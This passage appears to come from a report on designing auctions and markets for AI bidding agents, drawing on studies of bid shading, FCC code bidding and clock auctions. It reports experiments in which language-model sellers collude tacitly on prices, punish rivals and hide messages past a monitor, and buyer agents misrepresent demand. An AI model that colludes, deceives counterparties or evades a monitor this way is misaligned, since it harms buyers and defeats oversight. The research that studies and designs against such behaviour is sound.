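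Goke and colleagues saw prices rather than individual bids, so they had to infer the shading. Other explanations seem weaker. Publishers had announced the change, and every bid request stated the auction type, so the programs' operators could have known the new rule. Fixed advertising budgets would push up the price per ad if publishers sold fewer ads, but in three of the four cases the number sold did not clearly fall. The number clearly fell only for company A in 2019, where daily revenue dropped from about $14,000 to $9,700 even though each ad sold for more.

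Some bidding programs adapted better than others. In three of the four switches, prices rose less for advertisers using the exchange's own bidding program than for everyone else. Goke and colleagues also cite Alcobendas and Zeithammer, who had the actual bids for one publisher. Three months after that publisher's switch in 2019, the bids for about half of the ads they analysed were still too high.

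A designer who tested the first-price rule for a month would have seen higher prices and fairly honest bids, and might have expected both to last. Agents built on language models may shade their bids from the start, because they can read the rule and work out how to do so before they first bid.

### How accurately language models bid

Shah and colleagues tested this with five models. Three copies of the same model bid against each other, and each had one chance to bid. Their private values were spread evenly between $0 and $49. The theoretical bid was two thirds of value in the first-price auction and full value in the second-price auction. The table shows how far the average bid was from theory, as a percentage of the average theoretical bid. The human figures are approximate because they come from summary statistics in older experiments.

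| Bidders | First-price | Second-price |
|---|---|---|
| People | 24.8% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 27.6% | 8.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.1% | 9.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.1% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.2% | 54.9% |

People and three of the models did much better in the second-price auction. GPT-5-mini, the only model that reasoned at length before answering, was almost exact in both auctions. Llama-3-8B, a small model, did worse in the second-price auction and was far off in both.

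These figures measure mistakes, not concealment, so an agent with a perfect score in the first-price auction hid a third of the item's value. GPT-5-mini's 0.1% means it understated its value by almost exactly the most profitable amount. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini mostly erred by bidding too high, so they revealed more of their value than theory recommends. Better reasoning made agents less candid under the first-price rule and more candid under the second-price rule. This is a strong reason to expect the payment rule to matter more as models improve. All five models are old, and current ones probably bid more like GPT-5-mini.

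When GPT-4o and Gemini did not bid their true value in the second-price auction, they usually bid too low, although this gained them nothing. People usually bid too high. Practice may not correct the models' errors. Shah and colleagues found no meaningful learning when they let agents see the results of earlier auctions.

When the item had a common value, even GPT-5-mini was 30% off in the first-price auction and 15% off in the second-price one. The winner's curse was worse for all five models under the first-price rule, as it is for people. The second-price rule helps, but an agent must still work out how to adjust for what its rivals know.

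### Learning programs that settle on low bids

Agents that meet in thousands of auctions can bid far below what theory predicts. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) simulated two simple programs bidding repeatedly for an item worth 1 to both, with bids from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. Because the values are equal and fixed, theory predicts bids of 0.95 under either payment rule if each auction is treated separately.

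The programs used Q-learning, a trial-and-error learning method. Each program kept a running estimate of how much every possible bid would earn in the long run. It usually made the bid with the highest estimate and occasionally tried another at random. In most simulations the programs played a million auctions. Average revenue per auction was 0.95 under the second-price rule and 0.24 under the first-price rule.

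Nobody had told the programs to cooperate, and they couldn't remember individual past auctions. Low bids persisted because of how the programs learned. Suppose both bid 0.30, so that each wins half the time and earns 0.35 on average. One tries 0.35, wins every auction and earns 0.65. The other starts losing, tries other bids, and eventually bids 0.35 as well. Now each earns only 0.325 on average. Both programs still have a higher estimate of what they would earn by bidding 0.30, based on earlier auctions, so they tend to drift back to it.

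In a second-price auction, a program that has outbid its rival gains nothing by lowering its bid, because the rival's bid sets the price. Even when Banchio and Skrzypacz started both programs at low bids, the bids rose to competitive levels in the second-price auction but stayed low in the first-price auction. The researchers also tried prices that mixed the winning and losing bids. The more the price depended on the losing bid, the more often the programs ended up bidding competitively.

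A seller can also keep the first-price rule and tell each bidder the lowest bid that would have won. Google began giving advertisers this information when it switched to first-price auctions. A program can then work out what every possible bid would have earned. After its rival moves to 0.35, it learns that 0.30 would have lost, and its high estimate of what 0.30 earns drops sharply. With this feedback, the simulated programs bid around 0.9.

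The remedy works only if the programs use the information in this way. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that it could backfire with programs that remember recent bids, because seeing a rival's bids also makes it easier to reward or punish that rival.

Later simulations suggest that first-price auctions are weak in fewer settings than the original result implies. Rawat (2023), in *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid*, varied ten features of a similar market, including the minimum price, the number of bidders and how the programs learned. Averaged over these settings, Q-learning programs produced almost the same revenue under both rules, 0.819 in first-price auctions and 0.813 in second-price ones. Going from two bidders to four raised revenue by 21%, much more than changing the payment rule did.

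The effect of feedback was also less clear. Showing programs the previous winning bid raised revenue by only about 4%. Revenue was about 9% lower when programs updated their estimates for all bids at once, which is the opposite of what Banchio and Skrzypacz found.

Which auction earned more also depended on the type of software. Second-price auctions earned more with a more advanced kind of learning program, but first-price auctions did better with programs that spread a fixed budget over many auctions, as many advertisers' programs do. Rawat warns that a low bid from a program saving its budget can look just like collusion, so a designer should find out what kind of agents are bidding before changing the rule to stop collusion.

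### Language models that avoid price wars

Q-learning programs need a very long time to settle on low bids, but language models can reach a similar result within a few hundred rounds. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both prices after every round but couldn't send messages. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention cooperating with the other seller.

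Prices rose well above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions had a large effect. Agents earned nearly as much as a monopolist would have when their instructions stressed profit a second time. They charged less when the instructions mentioned that a lower price usually sells more units, though still more than the competitive price.

The agents kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the trials and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. Prices then rose by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. Notes about undercutting the competitor lowered them by a similar amount.

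More capable models don't necessarily compete harder. When Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, prices averaged 1.79, closer to the monopoly price of 1.92 than to the competitive price of 1.47.

They also put GPT-4 agents in a first-price auction like Banchio and Skrzypacz's, and told them after each round what bid would have been enough to win. When the agents were instructed that higher bids win more often, they bid close to full value. When they were instructed that lower bids mean lower payments, each agent earned 11.5% of the item's value per auction on average, so the winning bid must have averaged about 77% of value. This feedback had restored competition between Q-learning programs, but it didn't reliably do so here. There were only 12 runs for each set of instructions, but the difference in profits was too large to be due to chance.

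High prices seem to depend on the agents being similar. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that pairs of identical, patient agents kept prices high, while mixing different kinds of agents weakened the effect. Telling agents to avoid collusion brought prices down almost to cost, but sellers who profit from high prices have little reason to do so. A platform has more control over the number and variety of agents it admits than over the instructions sellers give them.

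Some evidence from real markets suggests that the number of automated sellers affects profit margins. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose after both firms in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

Switching to a second-price auction may not stop agents that can plan ahead from colluding. Suppose Ana's and Ben's agents agree to take turns winning. On Ana's turn, her agent bids its full $100 and Ben's bids almost nothing, so she pays almost nothing. Ben's agent can't profit by breaking the agreement, because it would have to pay $100 for a camera worth $90 to him. In a first-price auction, Ana's agent would have to bid low to benefit, so Ben's could easily outbid it.

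Banchio and Skrzypacz calculate that two bidders with equal values can keep taking turns winning a first-price auction with very small bid steps only if each values a dollar of profit in the next auction at 62 cents or more today. In a second-price auction, almost any amount of patience is enough. Banchio and Skrzypacz's simple programs couldn't take turns because they couldn't remember whose turn it was, but language-model agents can.

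Fish and colleagues didn't test second-price auctions, so their results can't show how often language models would find this scheme. Models would probably find it more often if they could communicate. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), where both buyers and sellers made offers, language-model sellers colluded more when they could send each other messages. GPT-4.1 colluded more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The sellers often earned less overall when they colluded more, so collusion can harm a market even when the agents do it badly.

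## Limiting what agents can see and signal

Two agents that take turns winning second-price auctions each need to see whether the other is keeping to the arrangement. Most coordination between rivals depends on this kind of monitoring, so a designer can weaken that coordination by limiting what agents see of each other and what they can say. But honest bidders use the same information to judge what an item is worth and to decide where to bid next.

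Suppose two agents sell brake pads. Each earns its principal $100 a week while both keep prices high, but only $60 once they compete. An agent that undercuts the other earns $140 that week, a gain of $40. If the other agent notices, it competes from then on, which costs the undercutter $40 a week. The two expect to meet for about five more weeks, so the total loss would be $200. Undercutting therefore pays if the chance of being noticed is below 20%. If the platform hides each agent's prices from the other, that chance falls and high prices become harder to maintain. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* derives the more general result that the less one seller can see, the more the other has to care about future profits before it will resist undercutting.

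### Hiding bids from rivals or from the operator

Rivals can use an agent's bids to coordinate, while the market's operator might use them to submit a fake $99 bid against Ana or to set next week's minimum price. A rule that stops rivals from exploiting the bids may not stop the operator, and vice versa.

Albayaydh and Zhao wrote an auction format for AI agents that hides bids from rivals but not from the auctioneer. Agents send their bids to the auctioneer, and software between the agents blocks any bid message to another bidder before the auction closes. Each bid also carries a commitment, a kind of digital fingerprint that stops the bidder from changing the number later. If agents sent only the fingerprint at first and the number after the close, the auctioneer couldn't react to bids during the auction either.

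Hiding bids permanently from the operator would also make collusion harder to investigate. Researchers could study the best-documented case of signalling through bids only because the FCC had recorded and published every bid.

### Code bids in the 1996–97 spectrum auction

From August 1996 to January 1997, the FCC auctioned 1,479 licences, one for each of three frequency blocks (D, E and F) in each of 493 numbered markets. After each round, it published every bid and the bidder's name. Companies bid in whole dollars, often in the millions, so the last three digits cost them almost nothing. Some used those digits to give a market's number, a practice known as code bidding.

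*Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) describes how US West used the last three digits of a bid to refer to a different market. US West was competing with McLeod for Rochester, Minnesota, which was market 378. In round 59, it bid $313,378 for a licence in Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod's bid of $287,000 had stood unchallenged since round 24.

McLeod took Waterloo back for $345,000 but bid for Rochester again in round 62. Two rounds later, US West made the winning bid for Rochester and also bid $62,378 for Marshalltown, Iowa, where McLeod had bid $56,000. McLeod then took Marshalltown back for $69,000. Its bids on the two Iowa licences had gone up by a total of $71,000, and US West had also challenged McLeod in several other markets.

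US West risked little by punishing McLeod, because McLeod was very likely to outbid it in Iowa. Some bidders reduced their risk further by withdrawing a code bid afterwards, so the rival could have the licence back at its old price. The FCC's later limits on withdrawals made this harder.

Bidders could also retaliate without a code. In round 160, NextWave outbid NorthCoast for Canton, Ohio. NorthCoast responded by bidding $1,339,011 for Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, which NextWave had held for more than 100 rounds. NextWave took Harrisburg back for $1,473,000, and NorthCoast won Canton. (NorthCoast ended many of its bids in 011, so those digits weren't a code.)

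Cramton and Schwartz used a program to search all 23,157 bids for such patterns, then checked the matches by hand and confirmed 37 episodes. The signalling bidder quickly won the licence it wanted in 12 of the 23 episodes with code bids and 7 of the 14 without, so naming the market seems to have made little difference. However, the numbers are small, and code bids were easier to find.

### How much the signals affected prices

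Only six of the 153 registered bidders signalled regularly, but they won about 40% of the spectrum, measured by the population it covered. On the D and E blocks, the six paid an average of about $2.50 per person covered, while other bidders paid $4.34. On the more competitive F block, both groups paid about the same.

The gap on the D and E blocks could have other causes. Sprint, which didn't signal, paid $6.16, and leaving it out reduces the average for the other non-signalling bidders to $3.58. When Cramton and Schwartz adjusted for Sprint and for differences between markets, such as population and early competition, they estimated that signalling bidders paid $3.06 and the rest paid $4.41. A similar adjustment on the F block produced a smaller gap, with $1.23 for signalling bidders and $1.47 for the rest.

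Prices were not clearly lower on the licences that bidders won by signalling. Cramton and Schwartz estimated a direct loss of $12 million to $18 million on those licences, in an auction that raised more than $2 billion. They warn against concluding that signalling was harmless, because companies punish rivals where competition is strongest, and prices there might have been even higher without the punishment. A company known for retaliating may also keep rivals away from licences where it never has to retaliate. This effect is plausible but hard to test, because threats that are never carried out don't show up in the bids.

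Cramton and Schwartz also caution that the apparent signals may be coincidences, and make no claim about any bidder's intent. The price gap therefore suggests that signalling benefited bidders, but doesn't establish that it caused the lower prices.

### A fixed menu and anonymous bidding

The FCC responded by replacing typed bids with a menu, which it called click-box bidding. Companies typically chose from nine amounts for each licence, from the minimum acceptable bid to about 80% or 90% above the current high bid, so they could no longer write 378 at the end of a bid. The menu also prevented costly typing errors, as several companies had accidentally added extra zeros.

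A bidder who can freely choose the last three digits of a bid can send any of 1,000 messages by adding less than $1,000. Restricting bids to a menu of nine amounts reduces the number of possible messages to nine, and every choice above the minimum puts more of the bidder's money at risk.

Limiting bidders to a menu of bids loses a little useful information about how much they value a licence. Suppose the current bid is $1 million and the next permitted bid is $1.1 million. A company that values the licence at $1.08 million can't outbid one that values it at $1.05 million, so the licence may go to the company that values it less. Smaller steps reduce this problem but can make the auction longer.

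A menu doesn't stop retaliation. Bajari and Yeo give an example from AWS-1, a 2006 auction that used a menu. T-Mobile held the high bid for Hawaii from round 55 until Cavalier Wireless outbid it. In round 117, T-Mobile took Hawaii back and bid on Columbia, Missouri, for the only time in the auction. Cavalier had held Columbia since round 62. It took Columbia back in the next round and never bid on Hawaii again.

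Anonymous bidding makes this kind of response much harder. The FCC introduced it in 2008 for its auction of 700 MHz frequencies. After each round, it published only the high bid on each licence and withheld bidders' names, losing bids and changes in eligibility. Under these rules, T-Mobile could have seen that somebody had taken Hawaii, but it would not have known whom to punish. The FCC still had all the withheld information and released it when the auction ended.

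The FCC had planned to hide bidders' names in 2006 too if competition looked weak, which it defined as total starting eligibility below three times the amount of spectrum for sale. The ratio was 3.04, so the names stayed public.

### Comparing four spectrum auctions

Bajari and Yeo looked for changes in bidding across four auctions with different rules. They counted a bid as a jump bid if it was more than 5% above the minimum acceptable bid.

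| Auction | How companies bid | Names public during auction | Bids at the minimum | Jump bids | Bids raising one's own high bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C block, 1995–96 | typed | yes | 51.3% | 4.3% | 2.04% |
| Auction 35, 2000–01 | menu of nine | yes | 98.9% | 1.0% | 0.23% |
| AWS-1, 2006 | menu of nine | yes | 98.5% | 1.1% | 0.08% |
| 700 MHz, 2008 | menu of one to three | no | 99.97% | 0.03% | 0.77% |

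The biggest change in jump bidding came with the menu of bid amounts. In Auction 35 and AWS-1, companies could still make jump bids but nearly always chose the lowest amount. In 2008 the menu left little room for jump bids, so their near disappearance is weak evidence about the effect of anonymity. The share of bids that raised a company's own high bid went up that year, against the general trend.

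Bajari and Yeo also tested for straightforward bidding, in which a company makes the minimum bid on the licences it would want if the auction ended after that round. They applied the pairwise test from revealed-preference activity rules to each company's changes between rounds. In the C block sale, the share of changes that passed was well below 100% in almost every round before round 93. In the 700 MHz auction, every change passed in most rounds after round 33. The other two auctions fell in between.

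The comparison of retaliation covered only AWS-1 and the 700 MHz auction, held in 2008. Under the loosest definition, there were 317 episodes in AWS-1 and 275 in the 700 MHz auction. Under the strictest, there were 38 and 17. The 700 MHz auction had more than twice as many bids, so the strict rate fell from about 23 to about 5 per 10,000 bids. But companies in that auction couldn't see whom to retaliate against, so many of the 17 episodes may be coincidences, as some of the 38 in AWS-1 probably are.

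The auctions also differed in the licences for sale, the size of the companies and the minimum opening bids. Bajari and Yeo couldn't separate these differences from the effects of the rules, and they acknowledge that bidders may have found subtler ways to collude. Their results are fairly good evidence that bidding became simpler after the menu was introduced, but weaker evidence that anonymity reduced collusion. They can't show whether either rule raised prices.

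### The information small bidders lose

Several companies objected to anonymous bidding in the 700 MHz auction. MetroPCS, a smaller phone company, argued that small firms need to know who else is bidding so they can reassure their financial backers. A lender that sees a large carrier bidding for the same licence has some evidence that the licence is worth the price. Peter Cramton, who had co-written the study of code bids, argued on AT&T's behalf that anonymity would make the auction less efficient. Verizon and Google supported the FCC's plan.

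The objection is strongest when a licence has a large common value, because bidders in an anonymous auction cannot tell a well-informed company's bid from an uninformed one. If this makes small companies bid more cautiously, the seller could lose some of the competition that anonymity was meant to protect. Bidders learn much less from each other's names when the item is a standard brake pad whose price anyone can look up.

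Alltel, another phone company, suggested a compromise: the FCC would hide names but publish each bidder's change in eligibility after every round. This would show how quickly demand was falling. But a large company's eligibility can be distinctive enough to identify it, so publishing only the total would be safer.

Releasing names after the auction works better for spectrum than it would for AI agents that trade every day, because an agent could use yesterday's names to punish a rival today. A platform for these agents would need to delay the names longer or publish only averages.

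### When AI agents see less of each other

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* tested the effect of hiding a competitor's past prices from one of two language-model sellers. Both sellers used a 32-billion-parameter version of the open model DeepSeek-R1. When both could see each other's past prices, they settled at an average price of $1.80, or 22% above the competitive level. When only one could, the average was $1.58, or 7% above that level.

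In one of these runs, the seller that couldn't see its rival's prices stayed at $1.60. The other seller tried raising its price to $1.65, got no response and eventually settled at $1.55. Each condition had ten runs, and the difference was far too large to be due to chance. But the experiment left one seller fully informed, so it doesn't show what would happen if the platform hid prices from both.

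Prices may have fallen because sellers can't copy a high price they can't see, rather than because the threat of punishment weakened, which is the explanation the brake pad example would suggest. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested for punishment directly. They copied a market in the middle of a run, forced one agent to cut its price in the copy, and compared the other agent's response with what it did in the original. Of nine language-model pricing agents without special training, only GPT-5.2 punished the cut, and on average it matched its rival's price cuts almost exactly. Most of the agents that wrote about price wars did not start any.

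Hiding rivals' prices should weaken collusion among agents like GPT-5.2, which respond to what rivals do. It won't help if agents charge too much because they have misread the market and would charge the same whatever their rivals did.

Agents can bargain more aggressively when they know more about the other side. Erdogan and colleagues studied final offers, where an agent tells the other side to take the deal or get nothing. These appeared in 17 of 30 negotiations between copies of the same model when the agents knew each other's exact limits, and in 5 of 30 when they knew only that a worthwhile deal existed. Hiding the limits removes some of this leverage, but it can also make agents miss good deals when they must search through many possible trades, as happened in the bartering experiment.

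Partial disclosure can also confuse bidders. In *InfoBid*, Yin (2025) ran second-price auctions with ten GPT-4o bidders. Telling bidders only that they were in the high-value group disrupted truthful bidding, and adding the group's average value made their bids steadier. These bidders didn't know their own exact values, so uncertainty may explain the disruption better than attempts to outwit rivals. A designer who hides names or prices should still tell each agent everything it needs to value the item.

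### Replacing messages with structured offers

A platform can also limit what agents say by accepting only offers in fixed fields, such as price and quantity. Liang and Xu (2026) measured the drawbacks of this restriction in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*. A buyer agent knew whether demand for its product was high or low, but the seller agent didn't. The two agents took turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, for up to ten rounds. The experiment covered nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, with 2,160 negotiations in each condition.

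| | Offers and messages | Offers only |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations ending in a deal | 98.9% | 96.4% |
| Share of possible gains captured | 95.4% | 92.8% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.98 | 3.15 |

Removing the messages therefore reduced the gains achieved by less than three percentage points of the possible total. For some models, it also changed how the buyer and seller split those gains. When GPT-5-mini bargained against itself, the buyer's share rose from 41.9% to 51.3%. Google's two newer models shifted in the seller's favour, and five of the nine models showed no detectable change. A platform can't assume that banning messages is neutral between buyers and sellers.

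Albayaydh and Zhao found that two small Llama models reached a deal in 90% and 93% of free-text negotiations, and in every negotiation with structured offers. Part of this difference was a measurement error. When the researchers read the smaller model's three failed conversations, they found that two contained agreements their software had missed.

The two experiments are compatible because Liang and Xu's agents always had formal fields for their offers, with messages as an addition, whereas Albayaydh and Zhao's free-text agents had to agree in prose. A clear, binding format for offers seems useful in both cases, and messages seem to add a small benefit. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) combines binding offers in one channel with ordinary messages in another. A platform that does this can restrict messages without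 changing how agents make deals.

Removing text doesn't stop agents from hiding information in their offers, because a buyer can disguise high demand just by placing a small order. In Liang and Xu's main experiment, buyers with high demand sometimes imitated buyers with low demand so that the seller would ask for less. A model used to classify the agents' reasoning detected this about ten times as often among high-demand buyers as among low-demand ones.

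### Why text gives agents more room than digits

A bidder could use the last three digits of a code bid to identify a market, but its rival still had to work out what the bidder wanted. An agent using ordinary language can offer to leave Waterloo alone if its rival gives up Rochester, say how long the deal will last and explain what will happen if the rival breaks it. It can also answer questions, so the two don't need to agree on a code first. Agents that do have a code could hide a message in a harmless-looking remark about delivery times, which a platform searching for words such as "collude" would miss.

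Limiting message length may not help much. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* describes a market in which an overseer agent read the sellers' messages to each other. If the overseer found strong evidence of collusion, the sellers could write only five characters at a time. Using only the characters on an ordinary keyboard, they could still choose from more than seven billion possible messages.

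In that market, each lot was worth $100 to buyers and cost sellers $80, so the competitive price was $90. The average price was $90.52 when sellers could talk to each other and $87.71 when they couldn't, though with ten sessions per condition this difference could be due to chance. When an overseer monitored the messages, the average was $86.24. But when the principal also threatened to shut sellers down if their profit margins were too low, the average was about $96 with or without the overseer, so the threat affected prices more than the monitoring did.

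The overseer came with a warning that sellers could lose their trading licences, so the experiment can't show how much the message limit contributed. The timing of the intervention may also matter. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) points out that experiments like this one intervene while collusion is forming, whereas a platform may face agents that have already settled on high prices.

Agents can coordinate without sending messages. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* gives the example of a seller that lowers its asking price by one cent to signal its willingness to cooperate. Requiring larger price steps would remove that signal, just as the FCC's menu removed code bids. Agents built on related models may not even need a signal. *Sticky Collusion* cites evidence that, when models can't communicate, those from the same family are more likely to make the same choice.

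In the brake pad market, suppliers have little legitimate reason to talk to each other during bidding. The platform could let them write only to the buyer, make them bid in fixed steps and show them the best current price without the bidder's name. It could also keep a full record for investigators. Suppliers could no longer warn each other about a shipping delay or an unclear specification, but the buyer could publish such information to all of them.

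## Making the truthful choice easy to recognise

An agent that can send only a price may still send the wrong one because it misunderstands the rule. In a sealed second-price auction, bidding below value can't save money, so an agent that underbids is making a mistake, even though its bid looks just like concealment. An easier format or a clearer explanation may correct such mistakes.

In *Engineering Simplicity*, agents wrote short plans before bidding, and these suggest how the mistake arises. Their most common plan in sealed second-price auctions was to bid just below value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only if the winner pays its own bid. GPT-4o planned to do this 66% of the time in first-price auctions, 68% in second-price auctions and 60% in third-price auctions, where the winner pays the third-highest bid and theory recommends bidding above value. An agent hiding its value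 for profit would have changed its plan when the payment rule changed.

### Obvious strategy-proofness

Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, proposed a stricter standard than strategy-proofness. Rules are obviously strategy-proof if, wherever an agent could first depart from truthful play, truth's worst outcome is at least as good as the departure's best:

max *u*(departure) ≤ min *u*(truth),

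where *u* is the agent's payoff and the maximum and minimum cover everything the other participants might do. Ordinary strategy-proofness requires only that truth does at least as well against each particular set of rival bids.

Suppose Carla's agent bids for a tripod worth $30 to her. The table compares truthful play with an untruthful alternative in a sealed second-price auction and at two points in a clock auction.

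| Situation | Choice | Worst result | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed bid | bid $30 (truthful) | 0 | gain $30 |
| Sealed bid | bid $40 | lose almost $10 | gain $30 |
| Clock at $20 | stay, and leave at $30 (truthful) | 0 | gain about $10 |
| Clock at $20 | leave now | 0 | 0 |
| Clock at $30 | leave now (truthful) | 0 | 0 |
| Clock at $30 | stay | a loss | 0 |

The sealed auction fails the test because the truthful $30 bid might gain nothing while the $40 bid might gain $30. The $40 bid is never better, since the $30 bid would also win whenever the price is below $30. But to see this, Carla's agent has to compare the two bids against each bid a rival might make. If it knows only the range of results each bid could bring, it can't tell a second-price auction from a third-price one, because in both it either wins at a price no higher than its bid or pays nothing.

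The clock auction passes this test. If Carla's agent leaves at $20, it is certain to gain nothing, and staying until $30 can't leave it worse off. If it stays past $30, it can only win the tripod at a loss, so it doesn't have to think about its rivals at all when deciding when to leave.

A clock auction also protects agents from a dishonest operator. Li proves that obviously strategy-proof rules can achieve exactly the outcomes an operator can deliver using only promises each agent can check for itself. In the sealed camera auction, a seller who saw Ana's $100 bid could invent a rival bid of $99. In a clock auction, the seller could still invent a rival but would have to decide when that rival leaves without knowing Ana's limit, and might not sell the camera. Even if Ana's agent suspects this, it does best to stay until $100. Her agent also never reveals that limit, because the auction ends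 when Ben's agent leaves.

Few rules are obviously strategy-proof. Li shows that when each participant either gets an item or doesn't, and money can change hands, the only such rules are essentially clock auctions, though each bidder may face a different price. Some other strategy-proof rules have no obviously strategy-proof version. For example, top trading cycles, a method for swapping goods without money, has none when three or more people take part.

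### How people bid with a clock

Li tested the idea with 144 students, who bid in groups of four for money prizes. Half the groups bid in sealed second-price auctions and half in clock auctions. After ten rounds, they played ten more in which a random surcharge of up to $3 made the format unfamiliar.

The students then divided four prizes worth up to $1.25 each, with their order of priority set at random. In one version they submitted ranked lists, and a computer gave each student in turn the highest prize on their list that was still available. In the other they took turns choosing, which is obviously strategy-proof.

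| Measure | Sealed bids or ranked lists | Clock or taking turns |
|---|---|---|
| Average price error, rounds 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| Average price error, rounds 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| With surcharge, rounds 1–5 | $3.99 | $1.83 |
| With surcharge, rounds 6–10 | $3.69 | $1.29 |
| Prize games with a wrong outcome, rounds 1–5 | 43.3% | 7.8% |
| Prize games with a wrong outcome, rounds 6–10 | 28.9% | 6.7% |

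The price error is the gap between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value. These errors are large compared with the profit of only about $4 that a winner who played well could expect. All the differences between the two columns are statistically significant.

However, a clock auction differs from a sealed-bid one in several ways, and Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2021) separated the effects of these differences in *Obviousness around the clock*. They repeated Li's auctions with about 340 people in Berlin and added three formats between the sealed-bid and clock versions. In one of these, people submitted sealed bids and then watched a clock run, with each bidder leaving automatically when it reached their bid.

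After the first three rounds, watching such a clock accounted for about half of the improvement from sealed bids to the full clock auction. Letting people bid live accounted for another 12%, which was not statistically significant. Showing them how many rivals were still in accounted for almost 40%. But only live bidding makes the truthful choice obvious in Li's sense, and with private values the number of remaining rivals shouldn't matter. Li's theory therefore explains little of the clock's advantage for people with some practice.

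Live bidding did better in the first round, with an average error of €6 to €10, compared with €12 to €15 without it. This lead disappeared after a round or two. An AI agent that starts every auction with no memory of earlier ones is always in its first round, so live bidding may matter more for it than for a practised person.

### How language models bid with a clock

*Engineering Simplicity* made the same comparison with four models. Three copies of a model bid against each other, each with a private value between $0 and $49. The table shows the average bid minus the bidder's value.

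| Model | Sealed second-price | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.5 | −$0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.6 | −$1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.3 | −$0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.3 | −$0.3 |

All four models bid closer to their values on average with the clock, and Gemma's large underbidding almost disappeared. These averages understate some errors because high and low bids cancel out. Claude's sealed bids, for example, typically missed its value by about $2 in either direction. But errors of $10 to $20 also mostly disappeared with the clock.

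The models improved even though the clock didn't show them when their rivals left. This result is useful for a platform that wants to limit what agents can see of each other, because the information that helped people in Berlin could also help agents coordinate.

They also didn't need to explain the rule to follow it. When Claude wrote in its plan that it would stay until the price reached its value, its average error was $0.27. When it left this out, the average error was still only $0.43.

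A clock auction requires many more decisions. Raising the price from $0 to $49 in steps of $0.50 can mean asking an agent almost 100 questions. In Shah and colleagues' clock auctions, GPT-5-mini stated the best strategy but never completed the step-by-step procedure, so it recorded no bids. A principal could avoid this by having simple software apply the agent's limit at each step, without giving that limit to the platform.

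### Explaining why the truth is safe

A platform that has to use sealed bids can still explain them better. *Engineering Simplicity* tested about twenty changes to the text that agents read before bidding in second-price auctions. The table shows how five of these changes affected the average absolute difference between bid and value.

| Change to the text | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
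| Lays out what happens if the bid wins or loses | $3.20 | $1.29 |
| Explains that the bid decides whether you win, not what you pay | $3.20 | $1.95 |
| Asks for the worst case of each possible bid | $3.24 | $3.07 |
| Asks what the other bidders will do | $3.16 | $3.93 |
| Instructs the agent to be risk-averse | $3.20 | $4.71 |

The two explanations that state useful facts about the payment rule worked best, while asking the agent to think about worst cases or rivals didn't help. The evidence for those two explanations is only suggestive, because their effects narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of texts tested.

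A real principal might well tell its agent to be risk-averse. But a low bid is no safer in a second-price auction, because a truthful bidder never pays more than the item is worth to it. An agent that bids low out of caution could therefore seem to be hiding its value when it is only following a badly chosen instruction.

An agent's written plan is a poor guide to whether an explanation has worked. After agents were told that the bid decides only whether they win, their bids improved, but none of their 600 written plans repeated the point. Asking agents to consider worst cases raised the share of plans that mentioned them from 2% to 43%, but had almost no effect on bids.

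A platform should also describe truthful reporting as safe only when it is. Li notes that Google's advertising materials for one of its auctions appeared to imply that the auction was strategy-proof when it was not. An agent that trusts such a claim could reveal its value and pay more as a result.

### Ranking schools truthfully

A single explanation worked even better in a school-matching experiment in the same paper. Four agents played students and ranked four schools, each of which had one place. The experiment used a procedure called deferred acceptance, in which each student applies to their first choice and each school provisionally keeps the applicant with the highest priority. Rejected students apply to their next choice until there are no more rejections. A student loses nothing by trying for a favourite first, because a later applicant with higher priority can still displace an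 earlier one. Ranking the schools truthfully is therefore the best strategy whatever the others do.

The four models nevertheless put 4.2% of school pairs in the wrong order on average, or about one pair in every four rankings. When the text included the statement "rejections only redirect, never eliminate", the error rate fell to 0.2%, or about one pair in every 80 rankings. Describing the process as a tree of acceptances and rejections reduced the error rate to 1.7%.

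Prompts to think further ahead made the rankings worse.

| Prompt | Average error |
|---|---|
| Standard rules | 4.2% |
| Think about the next application if rejected | 7.8% |
| Think about the next two | 5.1% |
| Predict what other students will do | 5.1% |
| Predict what they expect you to do | 9.1% |

Gemma's error rose from 2.6% to 14.3% when it was prompted to consider what others expected of it, while Gemini's fell slightly. The researchers suggest that these prompts give a model more to strategise about without helping it recognise that no strategy is needed.

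The experiment also included an obviously strategy-proof version, which was possible because of how the schools' priorities were arranged. Students were asked in turn whether a particular school was their favourite among those left, and a student who said yes got the place immediately. No model made errors in the recorded rankings, but this result is almost meaningless because errors were counted by comparing pairs of schools. A student who got a place after one choice left no pair to compare and automatically scored zero errors. Wrong yes-or-no answers also might not appear in the ranking.

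The researchers checked the individual decisions and found that Claude made 16 errors in 194 decisions (8.2%), Gemma made 3 in 210 (1.4%), and Gemini and GPT-4o made none. These rates can't be compared with the 4.2% for full rankings, which is based on pairs of schools rather than decisions, so the test doesn't show whether the sequential version reduced errors.

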